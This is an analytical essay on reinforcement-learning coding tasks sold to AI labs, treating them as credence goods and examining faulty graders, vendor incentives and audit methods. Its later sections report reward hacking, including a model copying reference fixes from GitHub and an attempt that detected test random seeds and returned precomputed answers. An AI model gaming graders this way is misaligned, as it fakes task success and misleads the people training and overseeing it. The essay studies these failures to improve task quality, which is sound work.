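# Reinforcement learning training tasks as credence goods: flaws that surface late or never

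## What an AI lab buys when it buys a training task

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a program or a second model scores the attempt, and a training algorithm changes the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The current wave of such training in language models began with OpenAI's o1, which learned from mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers. Labs now use a much wider range of tasks. Most of these have to be built from scratch, and labs buy many of them from outside firms.

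An AI lab that buys a training task with faulty marking may discover the fault only late in training, may blame its own methods instead, or may never discover it. Economists call a product a credence good when its buyer cannot reliably judge its quality even after using it. Car repairs are a common example, and training tasks plausibly qualify too.

### A coding task from end to end

People in the industry use its terms loosely. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 of them for the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, define a task as a prompt, which tells the model what to do, plus a grader, which scores the result. The grader may be a set of software tests, a script that compares an answer with the right one, or a language model that marks against a list of criteria. The environment is the software in which the model acts, such as a code repository, a spreadsheet program or a copy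 of a holiday-rental website. One website copy can hold hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment often has only one. Each try by the model is called an attempt or a rollout.

Many coding tasks come from GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code. A user reports a fault (an "issue"), and a developer submits a fix along with tests that fail while the fault is present. *The Verification Horizon*, by Alibaba's Qwen Team (2026), describes the team's pipeline for turning such a record into a task. The pipeline separates the fix from the tests, restores the repository to its state before the fix, and packs everything into a container, a sealed software package that runs the same way on any machine. It uses the issue as the prompt and the tests as the grader. It then checks that the tests fail on the faulty code and pass once the developer's fix is applied.

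A training task includes much more than its prompt. In *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (2024), Pan, Wang and colleagues released 2,438 such tasks from 11 repositories. The average task has an issue of about 240 words, a codebase of some 970 files and 340,000 lines, and roughly 760 tests, ten of which must go from failing to passing.

One SWE-Gym task concerns moto, a library that imitates Amazon's cloud services so that programmers can test their software without using the real ones. A user reported that moto raised no error when asked to remove a permission that did not exist, whereas Amazon's service raises a ResourceNotFoundException. The model gets this report and the repository, but never sees the tests. It opens files, runs commands and edits code until it submits its edits or runs out of turns. Prime Intellect set the limit at 200 turns for the model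 it documented in *INTELLECT-3* (2025); Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) allowed 80 tool calls in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* The grader then runs the hidden tests. The attempt earns a reward of 1 if all of them pass and 0 otherwise, regardless of how tidy the code is or what reasoning led to it.

### How rewards change the model

A single reward is hard to interpret, because a pass on an easy task means less than a pass on a hard one. DeepSeek proposed a simple remedy in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), and its method, group relative policy optimization or GRPO, is now a common training algorithm. The model makes several attempts at the same task, and the algorithm scores each attempt against the rest of its group:

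$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of attempt $i$, and $A_i$ is its "advantage". The algorithm makes the steps of an attempt more likely in future if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The older method, PPO, trains a second model of about the same size to estimate the expected reward. GRPO uses the group average instead, which saves a lot of memory and computation. DeepSeek drew 64 attempts per mathematics question, and Zhang and colleagues drew eight per coding task.

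If seven of eight attempts pass, the average reward is 0.875 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so each pass gets an advantage of about +0.38 and the failure gets about −2.65. If all eight fail or all eight pass, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero, so the task contributes nothing to the update, although the lab has paid for the computation. This can waste useful information on software tasks, where, as *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out, eight failures may vary greatly in how sensibly the model debugged. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, dealt with the problem by discarding all-pass and all-fail groups and drawing more tasks until the batch was full.

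These dead groups are common. Zhang and colleagues trained a small model three times on 512 SWE-Gym tasks, and only 2,365 of the 3,840 groups in those runs (62%) contained differing rewards. Each training step combined 128 attempts at 16 tasks into one change of the weights, so the effect of each task was mixed with that of fifteen others.

Buyers therefore want tasks of middling difficulty. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees asked for a pass rate of at least 2 or 3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts, and one suggested retiring a task at around 70%. But a task's pass rate depends on the model attempting it. A task that is useless at the start of a training run can become learnable some steps later, and one that was useful for training last year's model may be too easy for this year's. This alone makes it hard for a seller to say whether a task works.

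### When the grader is wrong

In the moto task, the issue named the type of error but didn't give the exact message that the hidden test required, "No policy is associated with the given resource." A model could therefore fix the fault exactly as the user asked and receive no reward. Before any training, the model used by Zhang and colleagues failed the task in all eight attempts, which would naturally suggest that the task was too hard for it. When Zhang and colleagues added the missing requirement to the prompt, the same model passed seven times out of eight.

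A false negative is a correct attempt that the grader rejects, such as a moto fix with a differently worded message. A false positive is a wrong attempt that the grader rewards. Zhang and colleagues found one in a task from pandas, a library for handling tables of data. The model's edits passed every test and received full marks, but they ignored the `into=` option, which lets callers choose the type of dictionary they get back and which no test covered. A short script that used the option gave the same result on the original code and the developer's fix but a different one on the model's version, so the model had broken a feature that worked before.

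In training, a false positive strengthens wrong behaviour. The harm from a false negative depends on the other attempts in the group. If every attempt fails, the lab wastes computation and overlooks a usable task. If some attempts happen to satisfy the unstated requirement, the algorithm pushes the model towards whatever set them apart, which may have little to do with the job.

The Qwen Team treats reward hacking as a special case of the false positive. An ordinary false positive occurs when the model passes by accident because the tests have a gap. In reward hacking, the model exploits a weakness to get the reward without doing the task, for example by finding the original fix on the internet or tampering with the tests. More training tends to make this worse, since the algorithm reinforces any trick that leads to reward.

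Almost all measurements of how often graders fail come from public collections of tasks. Zhang and colleagues found that 55% of the SWE-Gym tasks they judged had a test that rejects correct fixes. Labs and vendors keep purchased tasks private, so this figure does not necessarily apply to them. Purchased tasks may be better checked, or they may have the same faults in less visible places.

### Who sells and who buys

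The market is equally private, and outsiders know it mostly through interviews and analysts' estimates. Barber and Denain spoke with nine people and received written answers from nine more, across environment start-ups, frontier labs and younger model developers. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026), written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, covers the same market and labels several of its statements about particular labs as belief. The two accounts describe the market in broadly the same way.

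Specialist start-ups and larger data firms sell training tasks to labs. Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35 specialists in January 2026, nearly all young companies with fewer than 20 employees and one to three customers. Mechanize, for instance, concentrates on software engineering tasks. The data firms, including Mercor, Surge, Handshake and Turing, became known for hiring people to label data and have since moved into environments. They appeal to labs because they can supply staff quickly. A lab that suddenly needs a few hundred accountants or doctors to write tasks can get them faster from Mercor than by hiring. Labs also build tasks in-house, which avoids the vendor's margin and keeps their training priorities secret.

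The specialists and the data firms became harder to tell apart in 2026. In July Mercor bought Deeptune, a New York start-up that builds working copies of office software and had already been selling to frontier labs and to Mercor. *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents* (Riley, 2026) explains that Mercor's network of experts writes tasks and graders, and Deeptune supplies the software in which they run. By then Mercor had $2 billion in annual recurring revenue by its own account (Lazarus, 2026, *AI unicorn Mercor acquires Deeptune after founder Brendan Foody backed the startup*). It had also lost Meta as a customer because of a security breach in March (Dina, 2026, *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*). Investors still backed the company, and in November its chief executive announced $750 million in new funding at a valuation of $20 billion (Foody,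 2026, *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*).

Specialists also kept raising money. Bespoke Labs, which simulates whole firms with their codebases, support tickets and email, raised $40 million, partly from people who work at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta (Dina, 2026, *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*). In October, Plato raised $16 million for simulated workplaces from backers including Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman (Stanciuc, 2026, *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices*). Some people who work for buyers in this market therefore own stakes in companies that sell to it.

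Training tasks have few buyers. About 91% of Mercor's revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026 came from companies that develop AI models, according to a financial document first reported by The Information and relayed in Chinese by 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”*. Mercor now also sells to ordinary enterprises, partly to reduce this dependence. Kourabi and Patel attribute most of the vendors' revenue to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and report that the three buy differently. Anthropic works with more than a dozen environment companies, is often a start-up's first customer, and probably wants many competing vendors so that prices fall. OpenAI uses fewer vendors but spends more in total. At Google DeepMind, researchers on separate teams do much of the buying. Losing one of its two customers would be disastrous for a start-up, but Anthropic can drop a vendor with little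 disruption.

### Contracts, reuse and what the vendor never hears

Barber and Denain found that deals commonly run to six or seven figures a quarter, with most single tasks priced between $200 and $2,000. A vendor can sell the same task to several labs or promise it to one. Two founders independently put the exclusive price at four to five times the non-exclusive price. Kourabi and Patel report that most of the specialists nonetheless keep their environments closed and sell them under exclusive contracts, though Prime Intellect runs an open hub. Labs also care a good deal about secrecy. Several largely stopped using Scale AI, once among the largest data contractors, after Meta absorbed most of it, because they did not want Meta to see which data they were asking for.

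If a task is sold exclusively to one lab, no other lab can find its flaws and complain about them. A task sold to many labs gets more scrutiny, but its flaws also reach more models.

Labs keep using tasks after a training run ends. They buy a copy of a website once and reuse it for later models; OpenAI has bought hundreds of these copies, according to Kourabi and Patel. Labs also keep the logs of old attempts and use them in later stages of training. One such stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates recorded examples of good work, and successful attempts are an obvious source of examples. If a grader passes a wrong attempt, the lab files this false positive as a success, and a later model can learn to copy it even if the faulty grader is never used in that model's training. Careful screening of the logs would prevent this, but someone would first have to suspect the grader.

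The eighteen people Barber and Denain interviewed consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important mark of quality, even though models had become less prone to it over the previous year. One said, "high reward must mean the task was actually solved, not hacked." A founder added that a grader needs many rounds of checking before it meets that standard. The sample is small, and vendors have an incentive to tell an interviewer that they care about quality, but the researchers on the buying side gave the same answer.

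Vendors often know much less about what happens after delivery. Barber and Denain asked one founder how much customers used the firm's environments for reinforcement learning versus producing examples for models to imitate, and the founder thought that would be "pretty hard to answer". Usage also changes as labs rework their training. A vendor in this position does not know which model attempted its tasks or what rewards the model received, and it will learn that a grader failed only if the lab notices and chooses to tell it.

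## Search, experience and credence goods, and which of them a training task is

Economists sort the qualities of a product by when a buyer can judge them. Phillip Nelson began the scheme in his 1970 article "Information and Consumer Behavior", which separated qualities a buyer can check before paying from those the buyer learns only by using the product. *Pharmaceutical Lemons* (2007), a law review article on drug regulation, repeats his examples, the style of a dress and the taste of a brand of canned tuna. Style is a search quality because a shopper can look at the dress in the shop, while taste is an experience quality because she has to buy the tuna to try it.

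Michael Darby and Edi Karni added credence qualities in 1973, defining them as qualities "which are expensive to judge even after purchase" (quoted in Lantzy, Stewart and Hamilton, *Credence Services*, 2014). Repair work was a typical example. *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts* (Emons, 1997) points out that brakes work equally well whether a garage replaces the shoes too early or in time, so a motorist whose brakes work afterward still can't tell whether he needed the job.

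The word "expensive" matters because a determined buyer can find out almost anything at some price. The motorist, for example, could have sent the old brake shoes to an engineer. Darby and Karni also described credence qualities as ones that nobody can evaluate in normal use, which sounds too absolute.

A single product usually has qualities of all three kinds. A shopper knows before paying that her tuna comes in a can, and knows after opening it that the contents look and taste like tuna. Checking that it really is tuna costs more. *Pharmaceutical Lemons* lists other things that would be prohibitively expensive for her to verify, including contamination, the workers' conditions and where the fish came from. Lantzy and colleagues explain that when economists call a whole product a credence good, they mean that its most important attributes are credence attributes.

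David Weimer and Aidan Vining use a further class, post-experience goods, whose effects a buyer has trouble judging until well after starting to use them. *Rationales for Public Policy*, Imperial's lecture notes on their textbook, gives the example of a drug with side effects that patients discover only by taking it. Even repeated use may not give them an accurate idea of the risk. Some writers treat post-experience and credence goods as the same thing, and *Pharmaceutical Lemons* concedes that the line between experience and credence goods blurs when quality takes a long time to show. For a commercial buyer, a practical test is whether a flaw surfaces before the next payment. If a lab renews a contract every quarter and a flaw surfaces in the fifth month, the lab has already placed its second order.

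### Hidden quality and hidden effort

This classification concerns when the buyer learns the quality of a good. Economists have separate terms for what the seller keeps private. Adverse selection arises when sellers know the quality of what they offer and buyers don't. Akerlof (1970) made this problem famous with the example of used cars in *The Market for "Lemons"*. Moral hazard arises when the buyer can't see the seller's effort, as when a roofer agrees a price and then leaves out the waterproof layer under the tiles.

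Neither problem requires a credence good. The owner of a used car may know about faults that the buyer doesn't, but the buyer will discover most of them within a few months of driving. This is adverse selection in an experience good, and the buyer at least learns which seller to avoid next time.

Both problems can arise with training tasks. Adverse selection occurs when a vendor offers a batch it knows is weak, or when a careless firm passes itself off as a careful one. If a vendor signs a contract and then cuts its reviewers' hours, that is moral hazard. If the lab can't judge the tasks even after training on them, it also can't find out that it made a bad purchase, as the driver of the used car eventually does.

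### The mechanic who diagnoses and repairs

*On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) brought the scattered models of credence markets into one framework. In this framework, a customer has a problem that is either minor or major, and he knows only the odds. An expert finds out which it is and also sells him the treatment. The expensive treatment solves either problem, and the cheap one solves only the minor one.

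Suppose a minor car repair costs the mechanic $100 and a major one $500. The customer may need either and get either, and in three of the four combinations he drives away in a working car. He discovers what he needed and what he got only in the fourth, called undertreatment, when he needs the major repair and gets the minor one. Overtreatment is the reverse, such as replacing the engine of a car that was short of oil. A mechanic can also overcharge by doing the minor repair and billing for the major one.

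Two conditions, liability and verifiability, can limit the mechanic's options. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) defines liability as the requirement that the seller provide high enough quality to solve the customer's problem. Verifiability means that the customer can observe and prove which treatment he received, though he still doesn't know whether he needed it. Getting the replaced part back from the garage is a simple form of verifiability.

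Liability rules out undertreatment. A dishonest mechanic will then overcharge rather than fit an unnecessary engine, since he can bill for one without fitting it. Verifiability rules out overcharging, and the mechanic's choice of repair then depends on his margins. If he charges $150 for the minor repair and $700 for the major one, he earns $50 on the minor and $200 on the major, so every car gets the major repair. At $250 and $550, he earns $150 on the minor and $50 on the major, so every car gets the minor repair and some still don't run. At $150 and $550, he earns $50 on either repair and gains nothing by lying.

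Customers who can see the price list can work this out. Dulleck and Kerschbamer show that mechanics then do best by posting prices with equal margins and treating people honestly. They suggest that garages which charge one hourly rate for standard job times may be doing this. The result requires customers to be alike and to stay with the mechanic after the diagnosis. They must also know his costs, which the paper calls a very strong assumption.

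The most important condition for the result is that either liability or verifiability holds. According to Dulleck and Kerschbamer, every earlier model of a credence market assumed one or the other, explicitly or implicitly. With neither, the mechanic profits most by doing the cheap repair and billing for the expensive one. In a later experiment with 936 participants, Dulleck and colleagues found that liability mattered far more than verifiability.

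The market for training tasks probably meets neither condition. A lab can count the tests in a grader, but the count doesn't show how hard anyone tried to break them. Outsiders don't see the contracts, so they don't know how often vendors accept liability for faulty graders.

### Organic eggs and faulty graders

Unlike the car owner, a lab usually knows what it wants. It can specify the subject, the software, the range of difficulty and the kind of grader. It has much more trouble telling whether it got what it ordered.

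That puts it closer to someone buying organic food. Dulleck and colleagues separate research on expert diagnosis, which they follow, from work on hidden attributes, whose usual examples are organic produce, tuna caught by dolphin-friendly methods and electricity from low-emission sources. In the hidden-attribute models, the buyer knows what she wants but observes neither what she gets nor how much it benefits her.

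Higher quality also affects value differently for a training task than for a car repair. A repaired car is worth the same to its owner whether the mechanic did just enough or far too much, but for a lab, a grader with fewer flaws is always better. Dulleck and colleagues associate this pattern, in which more quality is always worth more, with experience goods such as wine. A training task therefore resembles wine in how its value rises with quality, but some of its attributes are like organic farming, which a buyer can't verify even after eating the food.

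The mechanic's tricks still have rough counterparts. A vendor overcharges if it bills for three rounds of review and carries out one, and it undertreats if it gives a complicated grader the quick check that suits a simple one. Overtreatment matters less as long as the lab decides what to order, but it could return if vendors began advising labs on what they need. For example, a firm would be both diagnosing and treating if it tested a lab's model, reported that the model was weak at spreadsheets, and then sold the lab a thousand spreadsheet tasks.

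The comparison with organic food also has limits. An egg from a caged hen may taste the same as an organic one and leave no trace in the person who eats it. Training with a faulty grader changes the model's weights, so it leaves traces that somebody might find. It is more like eating contaminated tuna, which causes a real illness but is hard to identify as the cause because the victim ate many other things that week. A vendor may also honestly believe that a faulty grader is sound, whereas a farmer knows whether he sprayed his fields.

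### The attributes of one task

A training task also has search, experience and credence attributes. The table shows how each attribute of a coding task is usually classed for a lab that buys the task.

| Attribute | What the lab must do to find out | Usual class |
|---|---|---|
| Does it run? | Start the software, apply the known fix and run the tests | Search |
| How hard is it? | Let its own model make dozens of attempts | Search if the vendor allows a trial, otherwise experience |
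| Does it reject correct work? | Read failed attempts against the tests | Experience if someone reads them, otherwise credence |
| Does it reward wrong work? | Look for faults in attempts that passed | Mostly credence |
| Does it improve the model? | Train with and without it, several times | Experience for a large batch, credence for a single task |

Difficulty is fairly easy to measure, though the measurement is less precise than it may seem. A model that solves a task 2% of the time has about a 27% chance of failing 64 attempts in a row (0.98^64 ≈ 0.27). A lab that rejects tasks with no successes will therefore throw out some that meet its own standard.

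A task that rejects correct work at least produces a visible symptom, because few or no attempts pass. But a task that is too hard produces the same symptom, and the moto task looked too hard until someone compared its prompt with the hidden test. Dropping such a task is less work for a lab than investigating it. Training methods that automatically discard groups in which every attempt fails, as DAPO does, save computation but also remove a chance to ask whether the task was hard or broken.

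People have even less reason to check a task that rewards wrong work, because a pass is the result they hoped for. To find the fault in the pandas example, someone had to suspect that a passing attempt was wrong and know which feature to test. Both examples come from a public collection, and purchased tasks may differ.

Improvement in the model is the attribute the lab ultimately pays for, and the hardest to assign to a single task. Suppose 1,000 tasks together raise a model's held-out score by five percentage points, an average of 0.005 points per task. On a test of 500 questions, one more correct answer raises the score by 0.2 points, forty times as much. The lab could see the effect of the batch if nothing else about the training had changed, but no ordinary test would show the effect of one task.

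Drug quality is similarly hard to judge. *Pharmaceutical Lemons* observes that drugs affect people differently, so one patient's recovery reveals little about a drug's quality, and only large samples and careful statistics can establish it. Most practising doctors can't do this research. An AI lab is in a better position than a patient because it can run controlled trials, but each trial is another training run, and the lab would need a set of them for every task.

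Lantzy and colleagues describe a convention of classifying a product by its most important attribute. Barber and Denain's interviewees cared most about resistance to reward hacking, and whether a grader rewards wrong work is mostly a credence attribute. By this convention, a training task is a credence good, even though a lab can check in minutes whether it runs. The theory also assumes that buyers know what they can't judge. Lantzy and colleagues found no test of this assumption among ordinary consumers, but the researchers who buy training tasks do seem to be aware of the problem, since they put reward hacking at the top of their list.

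### The price of finding out

If a credence attribute is one that costs too much to judge, its class depends on who is judging. Let $F$ be the fixed cost of setting up a team and tools to audit graders, $N$ the number of tasks they will examine, and $m$ the extra cost of examining each one. Let $q$ be the share of tasks with a flaw and $L$ the loss from a flaw that stays in place. If the audit catches every flaw, it pays when

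$$\frac{F}{N} + m < qL$$

In an invented example, auditing costs $400,000 to set up plus $60 per task, one task in five has a flaw, and each flaw costs the lab $1,000. Before its own cost, auditing saves an expected $200 per task. A lab with 10,000 tasks would pay $40 + $60 = $100 per task, so it audits them and learns which are flawed. A lab with 1,000 tasks would pay $400 + $60 = $460 per task, so it doesn't. The same task is therefore an experience good for the large lab and a credence good for the small one.

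A flaw also causes a greater loss when a lab reuses the task for several models than when it trains on the task once. Price matters too. *An Objective Measure of Search versus Experience Goods* (Laband, 1991) proposed using a product's price to measure how much a buyer gains from investigating it beforehand, because buyers lose more when an expensive product disappoints. By this reasoning, a $2,000 task should get more scrutiny than a $200 one. But the price is only part of the possible loss, since a flawed grader in the $200 task can waste just as much computation and teach a model the same bad habit.

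Large labs are probably better than small buyers at checking tasks one by one, but it is less clear that they are better at tracing a model's bad behavior back to the tasks that caused it. A large training run may mix tasks from a dozen vendors while several teams adjust the recipe, which makes a fault harder to trace. A small group that trains on a few hundred tasks can read them all. At Google DeepMind, where separate teams do much of the buying, one team may know that a vendor's graders are poor while another orders from that vendor.

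Better tests can also change which class a good belongs to. *The Economic Value and Pricing of Personalized Medicine* describes companion diagnostics, tests of whether a treatment will work for a particular patient. With such a test, the patient no longer has to take the drug to learn its value, so an experience good becomes a search good. A lab could do the same for training tasks by using a model to check their graders for loopholes before buying them. This would help only with the loopholes that model could find, though, and the next model trained on the task might find others.

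### The argument in five premises

The case for treating training tasks as credence goods rests on these claims:

1. Inspection at delivery misses some flaws.
2. Some of the flaws it misses surface only after many training steps.
3. When a flaw does show, the lab sometimes blames its own training recipe.
4. Some flaws nobody ever traces to the task.
5. The vendor knows more about the quality of its tasks than the lab does.

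If they hold for enough tasks, a vendor can save money on quality without losing the sale or the customer, and a careful vendor has trouble proving that it deserves a higher price. It is enough that the vendor can expect a good share of flaws, not necessarily most, to go unpunished.

If only the first premise were true, training tasks would be ordinary experience goods, because the lab would find the missed flaws soon after it began training and could stop buying from the vendor responsible. The second premise makes them post-experience goods, and a lab could deal with the delay in finding flaws by holding back part of the payment until it had used the tasks for a while.

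Misattribution is harder to deal with because waiting doesn't fix it. Emons notes that a wisdom tooth may start to hurt even though it was in perfect condition at the last check-up, so a toothache doesn't prove that the dentist missed anything. A patient can therefore blame a good dentist or excuse a bad one. Similarly, when a training run goes wrong, the lab may abandon a sensible learning rate and buy more of the faulty tasks, or drop a careful vendor over a mistake the lab made itself.

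The fourth premise describes credence goods in the strict sense. A refund clause can't protect the lab from a flaw that never leads to a claim, however long the lab withholds payment.

Only evidence about real tasks and training runs can settle the first four premises. The fifth is about the seller, and it needs some revision before it can support the argument.

### When the vendor doesn't know either

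In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model, the mechanic who examines the car learns what is wrong with it. The vendor of a training task often doesn't know what is wrong with the task. The developer who wrote the hidden test in the moto task was fixing a library, not writing an exam. A firm that packaged the same record for sale could easily have missed the unstated requirement, and would then have known no more about the flaw than the buyer.

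This is a serious objection to the fifth premise as it stands. If neither side knows about a flaw, the vendor isn't exploiting the lab by delivering the task. Both have had bad luck, and the price can allow for the average number of such flaws.

But a vendor can be unaware of the flaws in its tasks and still know how hard it looked for them. It knows whether a second engineer read the tests, whether anyone tried to cheat the grader, and which models attempted the task and how many times. The lab sees only the finished task and whatever the vendor chooses to report about how it was made.

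Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006) leave this case out of their framework. In a footnote, they set aside experts who differ in ability and experts whose diagnostic effort is unobservable, on the grounds that these problems are less specific to credence goods. They took up hidden effort in *Experts vs. Discounters* (2007), in which diagnosis is costly, customers can't observe the effort, and experts compete with discounters who can't diagnose. A vendor that audits its graders is in a similar position to these experts when a rival automatically turns GitHub records into tasks and ships them without anyone reading them. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer (2020) list investment in more precise diagnosis among the field's more recent themes.

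Review effort that the buyer can't see can greatly change how many flawed tasks a vendor delivers. Suppose, with invented figures, that a vendor has written 1,000 tasks, 300 of them flawed, and that each round of review costs $50 per task and finds half of the remaining flaws. After three rounds, about 38 flawed tasks are left. Skipping all three rounds saves the vendor $150,000 and leaves all 300. Either way, the vendor doesn't know which tasks are flawed, and it hasn't lied about any particular one. Real reviews would find less in each round as the easy flaws disappeared, but the temptation to skip review doesn't depend on the exact numbers.

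The fifth premise should therefore be that the vendor knows how much checking it did and the lab doesn't. This is much easier to defend, and most of the argument still holds. The vendor can still skimp on checking, since moral hazard requires only that the lab can't see its effort. It can still bill for reviews that never took place. Careless vendors can still pass as careful ones, because a vendor knows how carefully it works even when it doesn't know what mistakes it has made.

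A vendor that can't tell its good tasks from its bad ones can't keep the good ones for a favoured customer and send the rest to someone else, so vendors in general can't be accused of doing this. Some vendors surely do know about particular flaws, for example when a reviewer reports a loophole shortly before a deadline and the firm ships the task anyway. No public evidence shows how often this happens.

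The change also affects which remedies make sense. A contract that obliges the vendor to disclose known flaws achieves little if the vendor knows of none, and may do harm by giving it a reason not to look. A duty to replace any faulty task avoids this problem because it applies whatever the vendor knew, but the lab must still find the flaw and show that it lies in the task. Records of the checking could also help. Restorers of historic cars often photograph their work step by step, and a vendor could similarly hand over its reviewers' notes and its failed attempts to cheat the grader. Such records would show that someone did the checking, but not how carefully.

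Even the revised premise may overstate what some vendors know. When a data firm has outside experts write tasks and graders, the firm may not know whether an accountant spent three hours or ten minutes testing a grader. It then faces the same problem with its contractors that the lab faces with the firm.

After delivery, the lab may know more about the tasks than the vendor does, since the vendor usually sees none of the training results. If the lab asks for a refund, claiming that a batch of tasks damaged a model, the vendor has little way to tell whether the complaint is justified, wrongly blames the tasks for a problem with the training recipe, or is a bargaining tactic.

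## What inspection at delivery finds and what it misses

The first premise is that a lab that inspects a training task at delivery will miss some of its flaws. Labs don't publish their acceptance procedures, but interviews and public task collections point to four usual checks. The reference solution should pass the grader, the untouched starting code should fail it, a second person should be able to solve the task without seeing the answer, and a model should succeed on some but not all of its attempts.

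### The usual checks

Running the grader on the reference solution and the starting code takes minutes and catches many broken tasks. In *Arctic-SWE*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) repeated both runs on 21,099 coding tasks from three public collections whose makers had already applied the same check, and rejected 3,238 of them (15%). In about half of the rejected tasks, the reference fix failed the task's own tests.

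But these runs test the grader on only the finished answer and no answer at all. They reveal little about how it scores anything else, such as a right answer worded differently or nonsense that contains the right keywords.

A further check is a blind solve, in which someone attempts the task with only the prompt to go on. *Quality Assurance*, a guide from the AI evaluation group METR for outsiders who build tasks for a bounty, requires one in most cases. A blind solve can expose missing files or a loophole in the rules. But if a grader wrongly rejected, say, 30% of correct solutions, a competent solver would still pass 70% of the time, so a single blind solve would probably miss the flaw. A solver trying to do the task properly also has little reason to find out what a lazy or dishonest attempt would score.

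The pass rate draws on many more attempts. One founder told Barber and Denain that a rate of zero is worrying because the task may be impossible, unless someone has solved it blind. A rate in the useful range is reassuring, but it doesn't show why the attempts passed. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) give an example in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, from a benchmark they repaired (a set of tasks for measuring models rather than training them). A leading model had copied the reference solution word for word from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of those tasks.

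All four checks can miss faults in the environment that appear only under load or after earlier attempts have left something behind. Auriel W, who has worked on reinforcement learning for Google's Gemini models, describes a mock sales database that returns out-of-date records when it is busy. The model takes a sensible step, loses reward for it and learns to avoid the correct procedure. In other environments, data left over from one attempt carries into the next. A single attempt on a lightly loaded machine would reveal neither fault. Dan and colleagues found a test runner that started up to 128 worker processes for small test files and then crashed, reporting that no tests had run.

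### Tests that reject correct work

Zhang and colleagues found that 55% of the SWE-Gym tasks they judged reject correct fixes, but they inspected the tasks far more closely than any acceptance check does. They asked two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, to compare every assertion (a single condition that a test checks) with the issue and flag any that might reject a correct fix. For each flagged assertion, the models wrote an alternative fix that followed the issue but differed from the reference in the disputed detail, then ran the tests on it. The task counted as flawed only if the tests rejected this fix and the model that wrote it considered it a reasonable reading of the issue.

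The models reviewed each other's fixes and debated in 374 cases, mostly ones where they disagreed or were unsure. This cleared 171 tasks. Of the 2,001 tasks, 1,091 were judged to have a test that rejects correct work, and both models upheld 963 of those verdicts. About half of the verdicts involved behaviour that the issue didn't specify. Others involved an exact string, a function name missing from the issue or an arbitrary design choice.

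The flaws were much more common among tasks that looked too hard. Zhang and colleagues sampled 512 original tasks and had a small model attempt each one eight times. Of the 77 tasks that the model never solved, 57 (74%) rejected correct fixes and couldn't be repaired by adding a requirement to the prompt, compared with 85 of the 435 that it solved at least once (20%). The two models that judged the tasks weren't shown the pass rates. Human labels from a separate research team, which covered most of the pool the sample came from, gave a similar contrast of 61% to 21%.

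In this collection, a task with no passes was more likely to be broken than merely difficult. A buyer who rejects such tasks avoids many flaws without knowing it, while saving them for a stronger model leaves those flaws to cause problems later.

Flawed tasks that the model sometimes passes are harder to spot. One pandas task asked the model to deprecate an old way of passing in data, which means warning users that it will be removed. The issue gave no text for the warning, but the hidden test required the exact sentence the pandas developers had chosen. The model passed two of eight attempts, a rate most buyers would welcome. In one training group, all eight attempts added a warning. The two that passed reproduced the developers' sentence, presumably from memory, and four others failed only because they worded the warning differently. Training on this group therefore rewarded the model for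 recalling a sentence from pandas.

The audit also has errors. Two of the researchers labelled 105 items without seeing the verdicts, and both agreed with 33 of the 45 flags they checked. They confirmed all eight flags on never-solved tasks but only 25 of 37 on tasks that the model sometimes solved, so the 20% figure may be too high. If only verdicts that both models upheld count, the figures are 68% for never-solved tasks and 13% for sometimes-solved tasks.

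### Tests that reward wrong work

Zhang and colleagues also looked for false positives among 1,854 different fixes that had passed. They counted a fix as wrong only if both models classified it as wrong and a script showed that it had broken something that worked before. By this rule, 26% were wrong and another 37% were undetermined. The rule does not count fixes that break nothing but solve only part of the problem. False positives were common at every level of difficulty, from 19% to 36% of passing fixes, so a buyer cannot use the pass rate to decide where to look for them.

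Liu and colleagues tested whether the graders would accept wrong fixes. For each of the 17,861 tasks that had passed their executability check, a model read the issue, the tests and the reference fix. It wrote plausible but wrong fixes, of the kind someone might produce from the issue alone, and scored them with the grader used in training. On 5,351 tasks (30%), a wrong fix received full reward. The model also wrote correct fixes that differed from the reference, and rejected 17.6% of the tasks because the grader marked such fixes wrong. Only 7,500 tasks passed the whole process, 1,233 of them with a rewritten issue. The records of these trials are the model's own accounts of what it ran, and nobody independently reran them.

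One of the three collections, Scale-SWE, is especially relevant to anyone who commissions tasks. Its makers had models write the issue from the tests, so that the prompt would mention whatever the tests required. This worked, and Scale-SWE had the smallest share of accepted tasks with an issue that needed rewriting. It also had the largest share of tasks that rewarded a wrong fix, at 36%. Writing the issue from the tests doesn't add any checks the tests lack, so a wrong fix can still pass.

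These rates measure how often a grader can go wrong, and it may go wrong much less often in practice. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) examines successful attempts that two open projects recorded and used to train models by imitation. Where an attempt's code differed from the reference fix, Rajan ran both versions on the same inputs. In the SWE-smith collection, 19.4% of 873 attempts gave a different result from the reference fix on a case that the issue described. Many of these differences were harmless, such as changes in ordering or formatting, and after a model reviewed each one, 6.9% of the attempts counted as wrong. The figure for the R2E-Gym collection was 5.4% of 485 attempts. No person checked these verdicts, and further model reviews of the SWE-smith cases gave rates from 6.4% to 10.5%.

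Some of the wrong attempts were blatant. One detected the tests' random seeds and returned answers from a prepared table. Another skipped the exact position in a nested data structure that the test checked. The graders had passed both, and both had gone into a model's training data as examples of good work.

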